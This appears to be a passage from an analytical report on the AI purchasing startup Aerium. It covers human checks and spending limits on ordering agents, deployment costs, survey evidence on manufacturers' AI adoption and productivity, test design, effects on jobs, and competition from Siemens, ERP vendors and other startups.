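As with matching records, whether a person's check is worth the time depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a buyer earning $45 an hour takes two minutes to check a draft order, which costs $1.50. If a wrong order for bolts costs an average of $150 to fix, checking pays only if more than 1% of the drafts are wrong, assuming the buyer catches every mistake. For a shipment of electrical steel, where a mistake might cost $10,000, checking pays if more than 0.015% are wrong. The firm might let the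 agent order bolts and tape by itself but have a person check its orders for steel.

An agent limited to $500 per order could still place ten orders for $400 each, so the firm also needs a weekly spending limit for each supplier. A quantity limit, such as twice the usual order, would catch an order that mixes up boxes and single bolts. The software should also stop placing orders when its data is out of date, for instance if the ERP connection has been down since the previous day.

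A firm can use the approval stage to estimate how often the agent is wrong, but this takes many orders. If buyers check 300 drafts and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That rate might be acceptable for bolts. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.015% would require checking 20,000 drafts and finding no errors, and few transformer manufacturers buy steel that often.

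## How the software is installed and what manufacturers gain

Before an agent can order even bolts by itself, someone has to connect it to the customer's records, set its limits and check its first few hundred drafts. At young software companies, a forward-deployed engineer often does this work. Aerium plans to hire several but has not said how they will work. At similar companies, the job usually has seven parts.

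### From the first visit to daily use

The engineer and the customer first choose a task. A good first task happens often, costs money when it goes wrong and leaves a record that the customer can check. Chasing late bushings meets all three conditions, while "seeing the full picture" meets none of them very well. Many factories struggle to choose one. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a 2021 survey of US plants in which 28% of managers said that difficulty finding a use for AI had prevented or delayed its adoption. Only cost, at 43%, was a more common answer.

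Getting the engineer access to the customer's systems can then take weeks, because the IT department has to approve each account and may want a security review. Among Canadian businesses with 100 or more employees, 30.0% called cybersecurity or privacy a barrier to using AI, compared with 11.6% of those with one to four employees, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026).

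Connecting the systems involves the extraction and matching described earlier, plus a lot of work to learn how each site records its data. For example, a planner may have entered a delivery date of December 31, 2099 for every order on hold. Software that isn't set up to handle this will report that those orders aren't due for decades. The convention is probably not in any manual, so the engineer has to notice the odd dates and ask.

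Next, the engineer tests the software on past decisions by giving it last year's records week by week and comparing the orders it recommends with what the buyers did. ERP systems often overwrite old values, which can spoil this test. If the record for March already contains a lead time that someone corrected in June, the software will appear to have predicted the delay. The buyers' choices are also an imperfect standard, since some were mistakes, and nobody knows how the orders they didn't place would have turned out.

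The software then makes recommendations on live orders for several weeks while the buyers work as usual, so its errors do no harm. If it does well, the buyers start approving its drafts.

Users are then taught how to use the software and when to overrule it. Statistics Canada found that 68.1% of the larger businesses using AI had trained existing employees because of it, and 30.2% had used outside consultants or vendors. Among the smallest businesses using AI, the shares were 24.0% and 10.7%.

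The software needs ongoing maintenance, such as when an upgrade to the customer's ERP system renames a field or a supplier redesigns its quotation form. Each new language model also requires repeating the tests on past decisions.

### Where the model came from

Palantir, an American data-analysis company founded in 2003, made the role well known. Its early customers included intelligence agencies, which could not send their data to a vendor's office, so Palantir sent engineers to them. The engineers built what each agency needed, and colleagues at headquarters turned the most useful parts into a product for all customers. For years critics called Palantir a consultancy, and it did not report a full year of profit until 2023.

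AI companies have adopted this approach because a language model does little for a business until someone connects it to the business's data and rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ forward-deployed engineers, and smaller vendors also need people for this work. For instance, the Government of Canada (2026) is supporting mode40, a Winnipeg company that sells AI software for factories, with $800,000 to expand its sales, deployment, customer success and technical support teams.

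### The fee and the engineering hours

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each customer pays $120,000 and uses $15,000 of computing a year. An engineer costs the vendor $150,000 a year and spends 1,500 hours on customers' work, so each hour costs $100. The first two customers make transformers and use the same ERP system. The third makes specialty chemicals and uses a different one. Maintenance starts in the second year.

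| Engineering hours | First customer | Second customer (similar) | Third customer (different) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a task | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Gaining access | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Connecting systems | 400 | 100 | 350 |
| Testing on past decisions | 200 | 120 | 180 |
| Running beside staff | 200 | 120 | 180 |
| Training users | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total installation** | **1,000** | **480** | **900** |
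| Maintenance per year | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| **Left from the fee, first year** | **$5,000** | **$57,000** | **$15,000** |
| **Left from the fee, later years** | **$75,000** | **$90,000** | **$75,000** |

The vendor has to pay for sales, offices and product development out of what is left. The second customer is much more profitable than the first because the engineer can reuse the ERP connection, the rules for matching transformer parts and most of the tests. The chemicals firm gets little benefit from them because it buys by the drum and by concentration, and its stock expires. Aerium is targeting several different trades, so its third or fourth installation may cost nearly as much as its first.

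The vendor becomes a consultancy if the custom work continues after installation. If every customer kept asking for new reports and special rules that took 900 hours a year, the vendor would keep $15,000 of each $120,000 fee, or 12.5%, compared with 75% from the second customer in the table. Three engineers could support 30 customers who each need 150 hours a year, but only five who each need 900, so the vendor would have to hire someone to serve a sixth. A consultancy can be a good business, but venture investors don't usually expect to be funding one.

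AI may make the custom work cheaper, as it did for joining data in Steiner and Bizer's tests. If AI halved the 400 hours spent connecting the first customer's systems, the vendor would save $20,000. The vendor would save much less on access and training, because those depend on how soon other people can answer questions or attend meetings.

An installation that loses money can still be worth doing, because it is one of the few ways a startup can learn what to build. Suppose an engineer sits beside a buyer for a week and sees her ignore nine out of ten late-delivery alerts. She explains that those parts have a month of slack, so the delay doesn't matter. The engineer then makes the software hide any alert that doesn't threaten a customer's delivery date. The buyer might never have asked for this feature, and the startup's next ten customers may all want it.

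A startup with a handful of customers can't easily tell a common need from one firm's peculiarity, and a global manufacturer that supplies half of a startup's revenue can get almost anything it asks for. Last year's custom features were product research if later customers now use most of them, and consulting if each still has only one user. The trend in hours per installation is just as informative, and Aerium's investors would learn more by asking about it than about the number of customers.

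### How many manufacturers use AI

AI use is growing quickly among businesses overall, but more slowly in manufacturing. Statistics Canada found that the share of Canadian businesses that had used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous 12 months rose from 6.1% in spring 2024 to 12.2% in 2025 and 19.2% in 2026. In the United States, 19.8% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks as of May 3, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

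The software vendor Digit's report *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026) used Census data to estimate that 87% of American factories do not use AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate of use in 2021, when 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used some AI.

| Group | Period | Share using AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
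| US factories | 2021 | 22.8% | McElheran and colleagues |
| US factories | Spring 2026 | About 13% | *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* |
| US firms, all industries | Spring 2026 | 19.8% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Canadian businesses, all industries | Year to spring 2026 | 19.2% | Statistics Canada |
| Canadian wholesalers | Year to spring 2026 | 7.9% | Statistics Canada |

Factories kept using AI between 2021 and 2026, but the two surveys measured its use differently. The 2021 survey was mandatory, favored large plants and asked about specific uses, such as sales forecasting and machine vision, that a manager might otherwise forget. The current Census survey is voluntary, covers firms of every size and asks one general question.

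The fourfold rise in manufacturers' AI adoption that Digit claims over nearly four years also partly reflects a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and started asking about its use in any business function. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, pointed out that the national rate was 10% in September under the old question and 17.3% under the new one. Manufacturers did expect adoption to grow by five to six percentage points over the following six months.

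The share of Canadian manufacturers expecting to use AI over the next year fell from 13.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 7.2% a year later, the largest decline of any industry. Statistics Canada has not reported manufacturers' plans separately since then. Planned use across all industries has since risen, but 52.7% of businesses still have no plans to use AI, according to *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026).

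Purchasing, Aerium's original specialty, is among the least common business uses of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey, collected from November 2025 to February 2026. Among firms that used AI, the most common use was sales and marketing (52%), while sourcing, production and distribution ranked at the bottom. This could mean that the market is open or that purchasing is hard to automate, and the survey doesn't show which. About 90% of the firms the Census Bureau contacted did not respond, so these figures are rough.

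### What happened to productivity in US factories

*Rise of Industrial AI*, a study by McElheran and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how AI affects manufacturers. The researchers worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its surveys, then linked the answers to each factory's accounts. The study measures AI use in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical difference between a factory and the average. It uses three methods to estimate AI's short-term effect on total factor productivity, which is the output a factory gets from a given amount of labor, equipment and materials.

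| Method | Data | Productivity change for one unit more AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Compare similar factories | 2021 survey | −1.33% |
| Compare factories with and without a reported lack of AI expertise | 2021 survey | About −44% |
| Follow the same firms over time | About 55,000 firms, 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |

The first method adjusts for size, industry, management practices, other software and many other factors, but plants that adopt AI may still differ from the rest in ways the survey missed. The second method tries to deal with this by comparing plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise with plants whose managers did not. The second group used somewhat more AI, and the researchers argue that this difference in reported expertise affects productivity only through AI use. The method therefore attributes the entire productivity gap between the two groups to the extra AI use.

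The 44% figure describes plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the expertise, so it should not be applied to a typical factory. These plants were about 3% of the sample and were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitized. The two groups also differed only slightly in AI use, so the calculation greatly magnifies any other difference between them. The researchers treat the figure as one piece of evidence among several. All three methods show an initial loss, but 1–2% is more believable than 44%. For a factory with $20 million of value added, the 1.33% loss is $266,000 a year, which could easily exceed the software's fee.

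Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster than others over those four years in sales, employment and output per worker. Among younger plants, each additional unit of AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity over the same period. Economists call this dip followed by growth a productivity J-curve. The evidence for the growth is weaker than the evidence for the dip because it leaves out firms that closed, and ambitious firms might have grown faster anyway. The data also can't show when the gains exceed the losses.

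The dip probably comes from disruption. Factories that used more AI held more half-finished goods and bought more robots. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most, and dropping good management habits accounted for roughly half of their loss. Ordinary employees at these plants reviewed performance figures less often and knew less about production targets. A purchasing department could make the same mistake if it cancels its morning meeting about shortages because the software now tracks them. It may then not hear from a storekeeper that half a pallet is damaged.

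Losses were smaller in plants that continuously produce a few products, where past data is a good guide to the future. In job shops, which make small batches to order, AI expertise did not even lead to more AI use. A large transformer factory rarely repeats a design and is much closer to a job shop, so the finding is not encouraging for Aerium.

The study measured machine vision, guided vehicles, forecasting and similar tools before ChatGPT existed. A language model can read the description of an unfamiliar part, so it needs fewer examples, and connecting it to an inbox doesn't require moving any machines. Both are reasons to expect a smaller dip from software like Aerium's, but no comparable study has tested this.

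Newer research covers more countries but provides less evidence about cause. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, a study by Calvino, Costa and Haerle of firms in 15 OECD countries, found that AI users tended to be more productive than other firms, partly because of the skills and technology they already had. TechInformed reported that an Atlanta Fed working paper from March 2026 found gains in labor productivity that varied by sector and were expected to be strongest in finance and high-skill services. In a December survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only 23% of Canadian businesses using AI said their costs had fallen, according to Global News' *‘Not a magic wand’*.

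### Nine manufacturers on the Prairies

A Canadian program could add evidence from real factories. mode40 and the trade association Canadian Manufacturers & Exporters (CME) announced the AeroTrace Initiative on August 4 (mode40 and CME, 2026). They plan to install AI systems at nine aerospace and defense manufacturers, three each in Manitoba, Saskatchewan and Alberta. The work covers scheduling, supplier performance, quality records and tracing parts through production. The manufacturer, mode40 and outside funders recruited by CME are each to pay a third of the cost.

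The partners were still looking for participants in August, and no results were public by early December. They plan to combine the nine projects into one anonymized paper on the benefits and obstacles.

That paper may be useful on obstacles, since nine firms can run into many different ones. It will be weaker on benefits. The announcement doesn't mention a comparison group, and mode40 will lead the technical work on its own product. Mode40's chief executive, Cameron Bergen, said the program "is designed to prove that value manufacturer by manufacturer", which is a different aim from testing whether the value exists. Manufacturers that volunteer and pay a third of the cost are also likely to be keener than most.

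Nine firms is also a small sample. If the software had no effect and each firm was equally likely to have a better or worse year, seven or more would still improve about 9% of the time. If aerospace suppliers generally became more reliable that year, nearly all nine might improve without the software.

The partners could fix much of this cheaply by installing the software at three firms every four months, in random order, and measuring all nine from the beginning. They could then compare the firms using the software with those still waiting for it.

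### What a sound test would measure

Suppliers' case studies usually report that a customer's late orders fell after it installed the software. This can't show that the software caused the fall, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. A utility that installed purchasing software in 2024, just before waits for distribution transformers fell sharply, would have had good results to report even if the software did nothing. Firms also tend to buy such software after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually closer to normal. Published case studies are also a biased sample, because suppliers choose to publish their successes.

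A comparison group removes most of these problems. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer installs the software for half of its product lines, chosen at random. Late orders fall by eight points on those lines, from 20% to 12%, and by five points on the others, from 19% to 14%. The software's estimated effect is the difference, three points, whereas a case study of only the lines with the software would have reported eight.

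The firm should choose its measures before the test starts, or it will be tempted to report whichever one improved.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Average value on hand, at constant prices | The firm cuts stock and runs out more often |
| Late orders | Share delivered after the date first promised | Salespeople start promising later dates |
| Purchase prices | Price paid relative to a metals index, for the same parts | The buyer saves money on a worse part |
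| Staff hours | Hours per order, including checking and correcting | The vendor's engineers do some of the work |
| Errors | Wrong parts, quantities and duplicate orders in a random sample | People look harder for errors in the software's orders |

These measures need to be read together, since a firm can improve almost any one of them by making another worse. The entry on the vendor's engineers matters most for a company at Aerium's stage, and a fair test counts their hours as well as the buyers'. If a forward-deployed engineer corrects bad matches by hand, the customer's buyers save time, but only until she moves to the next customer.

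The test also needs about 900 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in late orders from 20% to 15%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A plant that finishes 100 large transformers a year would take 18 years to fill both groups. It could get an answer within months by counting deliveries from its suppliers instead, since each transformer has many purchased parts. But deliveries from one supplier are often late together, so the plant would need more than 900 in each group, and it should randomly assign suppliers rather than individual orders to the groups.

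A manufacturer that compares a plant using the software with another of its own plants will underestimate the software's effect if the plants learn from each other. McElheran and colleagues estimated that plants without AI had 40% higher labor productivity if other plants in the same firm used it. The size of that estimate deserves the same caution as the 44% loss, because it comes from a similar method.

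### The effect on jobs

Aerium told ERA's audience that its software lets manufacturers do two to three times more work without adding headcount. This is compatible with Trotman's aim of not replacing people's work if the customer is growing. If five buyers handle 1,000 orders a month and orders double to 2,000, software that doubles each buyer's output lets the same five people handle them all. Nobody loses a job, but the firm doesn't hire the five extra buyers it would otherwise have needed.

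The two claims conflict when the work doesn't grow that fast. If each buyer's output doubles, the firm needs only two and a half buyers to handle 1,000 orders a month. If orders grow by 10% a year, the workload takes more than seven years to double. If two of the five buyers retire during the first five years, the firm can keep the other three and hire one, because by then it needs about four. But after the first year it needs fewer than three and still has five. Whether it keeps them depends on the owner's patience and whether they have other useful work, such as finding a second supplier of bushings.

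A transformer factory already running at capacity can't double its orders, however efficient its purchasing is. Its purchasing staff can therefore do twice as much work only if the firm finds something new for them to do.

The January claim also requires the software to take over a large part of a buyer's job. It must save half of her working time to double her output, and two-thirds to triple it. If routine orders and reminders take 40% of her week, software that did all of them perfectly would raise her output by about 67%. The rest of her week goes to negotiating, visiting suppliers and dealing with problems. Aerium's multiple might well be accurate for one task, such as comparing quotes, but it's hard to believe for a whole job.

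Surveys have found few job losses so far. In the Census data, only 2% of firms had AI-related employment decreases, and 66% of users relied on AI solely to assist with tasks, Bonney and colleagues reported. In Canada's 2025 survey, nearly 90% of businesses using AI reported no change in employment, according to BetaKit's *StatsCan finds AI adoption has doubled in businesses*. Neither result captures the effect Aerium advertised, which is that a growing firm doesn't hire a buyer it would have hired without the software.

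The same Census data suggest that the effects of light AI use on jobs today may be a poor guide to the effects of heavier use later. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report employment decreases. After accounting for these factors, researchers found no significant link between the number of tasks for which workers used AI and employment decreases. A company that wants to run its customers' daily operations is aiming for the broader kind of use.

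Evidence from factories suggests job cuts first and growth later. McElheran and colleagues found that AI use reduced the number of workers in the short term, and that wages also fell at older plants. But from 2017 to 2021, one more unit of AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth, while employment in manufacturing as a whole shrank by 1.5%. The data don't identify individual workers, so the people who lost jobs may not be the ones who gained them later.

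Junior purchasing staff may be most at risk from the software. They learn which suppliers exaggerate and which parts are always short by handling routine orders. If an agent handles all of those orders, the firm may save a junior salary now but find in ten years that nobody has learned enough to replace its senior buyer, which is the problem Trotman says the software should ease. The firm could avoid this by having trainees check the agent's drafts and call the suppliers themselves, though that would take up some of the hours it hoped to save.

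## Rivals and the aim of becoming the next Siemens

Trotman chose Siemens, Honeywell and Emerson as models because, in his words, each has become "an operating layer" for manufacturers and distributors, meaning technology that these businesses use to run their daily work. "We essentially want to be the next evolution of that," he told Scott.

Aerium has only just hired its first employee, so reaching Siemens's size is a remote prospect. Comparing the companies' roles in factories is more useful. Factories depend on suppliers for several kinds of technology, and the three companies mostly provide a different kind from the one Aerium has described.

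### From the oven to the office

Engineers often sort a factory's systems into the levels of ISA-95, a standard for connecting business software with control systems. The OPC Foundation, an industry group that publishes standards for exchanging industrial data, describes five levels in *ISA-95*. The table applies them to one job in a transformer factory, drying the paper insulation so that moisture doesn't weaken it.

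| Level | What it covers | Example | Typical time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Physical process | Moisture leaves the paper in a heated vacuum oven | – |
| 1 | Sensors and actuators | A probe measures the temperature, and a valve lets in more heat | – |
| 2 | Automatic control | A controller compares the temperature with the target and adjusts the valve | Fractions of a second |
| 3 | Production management | Software schedules the next coils and records how long each one dried | Seconds to days |
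| 4 | Business planning | The ERP system records the customer's order and the purchase of the paper | Days to months |

At level 3, "real time" means having information within a few seconds of an event on the shop floor. At level 4, a daily update, or one a few hours after a shift ends, is enough. Software that copies the ERP system every night is therefore fast enough to deal with a bushing that will be five weeks late, but too slow for an overheating oven.

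The standard mainly concerns how level 3 systems exchange information with each other and with level 4 systems. It covers materials, equipment, the physical assets that make up the equipment, and people's roles and qualifications. Engineers have clearly long known about the gap between the shop floor and the office. A common format makes two systems easier to connect, but it can't fill in missing data such as lead times.

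Siemens, Honeywell and Emerson are strongest at levels 1 and 2, where they sell sensors, valves and controllers. They also sell level 3 software. For example, Siemens' guide to ISA-95 places production management software at level 3 and lists two of the company's Opcenter products as related to the standard. The guide gives ERP as the typical level 4 system, and the best-known ERP vendors are companies such as SAP, Oracle and Microsoft.

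On the ISA-95 scale, SAP is a closer model for Aerium than Siemens, because nearly everything Aerium has described happens at level 4, including purchasing, price monitoring and joining up office records. "Monitoring operations" could extend to level 3, for instance to show which coils are waiting for the oven, but Aerium hasn't said so. It also hasn't reported any product that controls a machine.

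One test of whether a technology is an operating layer is what happens when it fails. A failure of the oven's controller would stop drying and hold up the coils behind it, but if Aerium's software failed, the buyers would go back to their inboxes and the factory would keep running, probably with more mistakes. Customers could become more dependent over time. If a firm had let agents place its routine orders for five years and never replaced two buyers who retired, it might be in trouble within a day of a failure.

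### The size of the three companies

Siemens is the largest of the three, with revenue of €83.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Jornal Económico's *Lucro da Siemens cai 11,8% para 8.488 milhões de euros* (2026). That total includes trains and medical scanners, so the Digital Industries division, which sells factory automation and industrial software, is a better comparison. Its revenue was €17.8 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Siemens Aktiengesellschaft (BIT:1SIE)* (2026). That was a little under a quarter of the group's revenue.

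Honeywell is about half its former size after spinning off its aerospace business. In June, before the spin-off, Honeywell (2026) forecast annual sales of $38.8 billion to $39.8 billion. The remaining company, Honeywell Technologies, sells automation for buildings, process plants and other industrial sites. *Ohne Aerospace-Sparte* (2026), an article from the aviation news site airliners.de, gives Honeywell Technologies' sales forecast for 2026. The table's figure for Emerson covers its last full fiscal year (Emerson, 2025).

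| Company or division | Annual revenue | Year | Main products for factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, whole group | €83.4 billion | To September 2026 | See next row |
| Siemens Digital Industries | €17.8 billion | To September 2025 | Machine controllers, design and production software |
| Honeywell Technologies | $20.0–20.1 billion (forecast) | 2026 | Control systems for refineries, gas and chemical plants |
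| Emerson | $18.0 billion | To September 2025 | Valves, instruments and control systems for process plants |

Aerium would need 150,000 customers paying the hypothetical $120,000 a year used earlier to match Emerson's sales. The United States has only about 60,000 manufacturers with 20 or more employees, so Aerium would have to charge far more, or sell equipment as well as software, to reach that size.

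All three companies are growing. Emerson (2026) reported a 7% rise in sales for the quarter to June, to $4.9 billion. Honeywell Technologies' sales grew 7% in the following quarter, excluding acquisitions and disposals, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Honeywell Technologies Q3 2026* (2026). Digital Industries' revenue fell 10% in fiscal 2024 and another 4% in fiscal 2025, but Siemens reported 10% growth for the division in the spring quarter of 2026. It expects growth of 8% to 12% in fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Siemens Posts Record Industrial Profit, Sees 9% to 11% Revenue Growth* (2026). Startups don't appear to be taking much business from them so far.

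### Why factories keep the same supplier

Siemens began with telegraphs, Honeywell with heating controls and Emerson with electric motors, and all three sold physical equipment long before they sold software. Their equipment stays in use for a long time, and a plant usually has to stop production to replace it.

Suppose a specialty chemicals plant could save $200,000 a year in fees and maintenance by changing to another supplier's control system. The new system costs $2 million, and the plant would lose $150,000 a day during the ten days it takes to install. The total is $3.5 million, which would take more than 17 years to recover. The existing supplier can therefore charge quite a lot more than its rivals before this customer has a reason to leave.

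Safety rules also favor established suppliers. Many plants have a separate system that shuts down a process before it becomes dangerous, and independent assessors certify the equipment. At SIL 3, a common certification level, the system may fail at most once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Assessors also examine the design and how the engineers developed it. A language model that can give two answers to the same question would be very hard to certify for this work. Purchasing software needs no such certificate, so the rules protect the incumbents' control business but don't stop Aerium from selling office software.

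When a controller fails, the plant quickly needs a spare part and a technician who can fit it. A large supplier can spread the cost of warehouses and technicians over thousands of sites. Aerium would have to build a similar network if it ever moved into control equipment. Customers also commit well in advance. Honeywell Technologies has an order backlog of nearly $19 billion, 24/7 Wall St. reported, which is close to a year's sales.

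The incumbents have bought much of the software they lacked. Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs Siemens' supervisory board, put the company's software acquisitions since fiscal 2021 at €17 billion, according to MarketBeat. Emerson bought AspenTech, whose software simulates and optimizes process plants, and has since finished integrating it, 24/7 Wall St. reported. If Aerium built something Siemens' customers wanted, Siemens could offer to buy it.

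### The incumbents' own agents

Siemens announced AI agents for industry in May 2025, before Aerium had joined an accelerator. The agents work behind a set of assistants that Siemens calls copilots, and a coordinating program chooses which agents to use for each task. According to Siemens (2025), the copilots cover five areas:

- **Design:** helps engineers use Siemens' design software.
- **Planning:** helps with production schedules and the allocation of resources.
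- **Engineering:** writes code for machine controllers from instructions in ordinary language.
- **Operations:** answers questions about machine data and suggests how to clear faults.
- **Services:** diagnoses equipment and helps plan its maintenance.

Only the planning copilot overlaps much with Aerium's product. A planner who asks it to move a job forward also needs to know when the bushings will arrive, and that date may be in a supplier's email. The announcement doesn't mention purchasing or reading email. Siemens could add both. Chethan built a graph at its software division that linked simulated ERP and engineering records, so Siemens researchers are already working on the underlying problem.

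Siemens said its agents could raise customers' productivity by up to 50%. This figure is an aim, not a measured result, and is no better supported than Aerium's January claim of "2-3x more work".

Siemens also planned a marketplace for its own and other companies' agents, and designed its agents to work with those from other companies. Aerium could in principle sell through the marketplace and reach factories that would ignore a direct approach from a Toronto startup. But Siemens would control the terms and could see which outside agents sold well before deciding what to build next.

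In November 2025, Siemens said it had 1,500 AI experts and would invest more than €1 billion over three years to expand its AI products. At that rate, it would spend as much as Aerium's seed round about every two and a half days. Its digital business grew 18% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, against a target of 15%. That figure covers much more than agents, so it isn't a measure of how many factories use them.

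Honeywell's closest product to an operating layer is Honeywell Forge, which it calls an "intelligence layer" for its automation business. Honeywell says its advantage comes from combining expertise with decades of data from equipment it has installed around the world. Emerson has a similar base of equipment, and AspenTech gives it detailed models of how chemical plants behave.

This data is most valuable for controlling machines. Snabe argued that leadership in industrial AI would require more than language models and would depend on real-world data and "the logic of physics and automation". His argument is persuasive for an agent that adjusts an oven or a distillation column. The data matters much less for finding out whether a supplier will deliver 18 bushings by May, because that evidence is in emails and order records, which Siemens has no special access to.

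### Startups selling to the same factories

Aerium's nearest rivals are other startups, most of which concentrate on one kind of work. Axya, Didero and Magentic focus on purchasing, which was Aerium's specialty in January. Atira and Forgepoint work on quotations, while Lumaril, Basetwo, Maneva and Symx.ai work on plant operations. Arrakis works across a whole company's systems, so it is closest to the product Aerium described in October.

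The table compares financing for Aerium and three companies that sell related products. Each amount is a single financing, not a company's total, and the last column uses October 2026 exchange rates. BetaKit's headline about Axya's round doesn't specify a currency, which on that site normally means Canadian dollars.

| Company | Main task | Amount | Type of financing | Approximate US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
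| Aerium | Joining records, purchasing | US$2.5 million | Seed round on a SAFE | $2.5 million |
| Axya | Purchasing | C$17 million | Series A | $11.8 million |
| Augmented Industries | Recording technicians' knowledge | €4.5 million | Venture funding | $5.1 million |
| mode40 | Scheduling, quality and supplier performance | C$800,000 | Federal government support | $0.6 million |

Axya's round was nearly five times as large as Aerium's. Axya was probably at a later stage, so the difference doesn't mean investors preferred its product. Government support for mode40 isn't comparable with either round because it doesn't set a valuation for the company.

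Customers would be better evidence than funding, but few are public. Augmented Industries lists Siemens as an early user, which also suggests that Siemens will use a startup's tool where it suits a job. Aerium's customer, a transformer manufacturer, may be equally impressive but has not been named.

A specialist can make a first sale more easily than Aerium. If a factory loses orders because its quotations take three weeks, a company that handles only quotations can offer to cut that to three days and cite other factories where it has done so. Aerium has to explain why the factory should connect its ERP system, mailboxes and spreadsheets before seeing much benefit.

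Combining a factory's data in one system should become more useful as the factory uses the system for more tasks. A quotation program may read a drawing perfectly and still use last year's copper price. If the same system also reads suppliers' quotes, it can use the current price and check whether the factory has the wire in stock. The IT department then needs to approve only one outside company instead of four.

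But the specialists can expand too. A purchasing program already needs bills of materials, stock levels, supplier emails and delivery dates, which are most of the data required to predict late orders. Aerium seems to have expanded this way between January and October, and Axya or Didero could do the same with more customers.

A factory comparing these products should give each vendor the same sample of its records and the same task, such as finding every open order that a late delivery will affect. Vendors' own success rates are hard to compare because each vendor tests on different data, as the record-matching results showed.

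### ERP vendors and AI developers

ERP vendors may be a bigger threat to Aerium than Siemens. They already have a contract with the customer, hold its orders and stock records, and have a record of which data each employee may see. An agent built into the ERP system can enter an approved purchase order without a new connection, and may come as part of a subscription.

Microsoft is particularly well placed because it sells an ERP system, Dynamics 365, as well as Excel and Outlook. Trotman says manufacturers lose information in spreadsheets and emails, among other places. In October 2024 Microsoft announced an agent for Dynamics 365 that contacts suppliers to confirm deliveries and warns of possible delays. This use is very close to the late-bushing example, and a factory that already uses Microsoft's products would have good reason to try the agent first.

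An ERP vendor's agent works best when the customer keeps everything in that vendor's system, but many customers don't. A group that has grown by buying competitors may have three ERP systems from different vendors. Each vendor would usually like to replace the other two systems, so it has little incentive to make them easier to keep. An independent company can treat all three alike and leave them in place.

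Aerium still needs access to those systems. The customer owns its data, but the ERP vendor controls the interface that outside software uses to read it, and can limit requests or charge for them. If a vendor charged $2,000 a month for access, the total of $24,000 a year would take up a fifth of the hypothetical $120,000 annual fee.

Celonis, a German company that analyzes how work moves through a business, sued SAP over this in the United States in March 2025. It alleged that SAP was using fees and restrictions to make it too expensive for customers to share their data with other software companies. A startup in the same position might run out of money before such a case ended. It could use exported files instead, but those are often a day old, and it couldn't enter orders through them.

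Developers of the leading AI models also compete for this work. OpenAI and Anthropic employ forward-deployed engineers, and a global manufacturer might prefer to work with either company directly. Aerium probably rents its models, so it may be buying from a competitor. It can reduce this risk by keeping its software compatible with several models, but it would have to repeat its tests each time it switched.

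The developers will probably go after large contracts first, because their engineers are expensive and every large company wants them. A 200-person maker of pump housings is unlikely to be an early customer. But it may buy a general-purpose agent for its office and ask an employee to connect it to the ERP system. This setup would be less polished than Aerium's product, and the employee might forget to limit the agent's access to data. It could still be good enough for a firm with one ERP system and 40 suppliers.

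### The case for a small newcomer

Large suppliers sometimes neglect smaller customers. Siemens took about €6 billion in data-center orders in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, and it will naturally put many of its best people on that business. In the third quarter, Honeywell sold its warehouse automation business and the business that makes handheld scanners and mobile computers. Distributors, which Aerium also wants as customers, use a lot of that equipment. Honeywell had its own reasons for selling, but it now has less to offer distributors.

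These firms may still be unprofitable to serve, even if they are neglected. A small manufacturer may have records as untidy as a large one's and a much smaller budget for cleaning them up. Aerium would need to install its software in a fraction of the 1,000 hours assumed earlier for a first customer. It has described only one of its handful of customers, a global manufacturer that Siemens, SAP and OpenAI would all be happy to serve. Several profitable installations at firms with 100 to 300 employees would be good evidence that Aerium has found customers the larger companies can't serve cheaply.

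Aerium may have an advantage with customers that compete with an incumbent. Siemens, for example, sells switchgear and other electrical equipment, so a rival manufacturer might hesitate to give it a full list of suppliers and prices. Aerium has no factory and makes no competing product, but customers would still have to trust it to keep their data separate from their competitors'.

Better AI models also help a small company by making custom software cheaper to build. Two engineers with coding agents can now build connections that once needed a larger team. A startup also has no older product to protect, while an ERP vendor that charges for each user may be slow to sell an agent that reduces the number of users.

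Cheaper software also helps Aerium's competitors. If AI cut the cost of a first installation from $100,000 to $50,000, Aerium could afford to approach smaller customers, but a rival could also replace Aerium for $50,000. Cheaper installation leads to a lasting increase in profits only if customers have another reason to stay.

### What might make customers stay

The joined data is Aerium's best candidate for an advantage over rivals. After two years of use, buyers at a large manufacturer might have settled 5,000 doubtful matches between part numbers. At $10 a check, that work would have cost $50,000. The software might also hold notes on why buyers overruled it, which suppliers exaggerate, and which dates in the ERP system are only placeholders. A rival with an equally good model would start without any of this data.

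How much protection this gives Aerium depends on the contract. If the customer can export the confirmed matches and notes in a usable form, the next vendor can start from them. If it can't, leaving is expensive, and a careful purchasing department will object before it signs. Aerium might do better to allow exports and rely on customers' habits, because a buyer who has used the same software every morning for two years will not want to switch to save her employer 10%.

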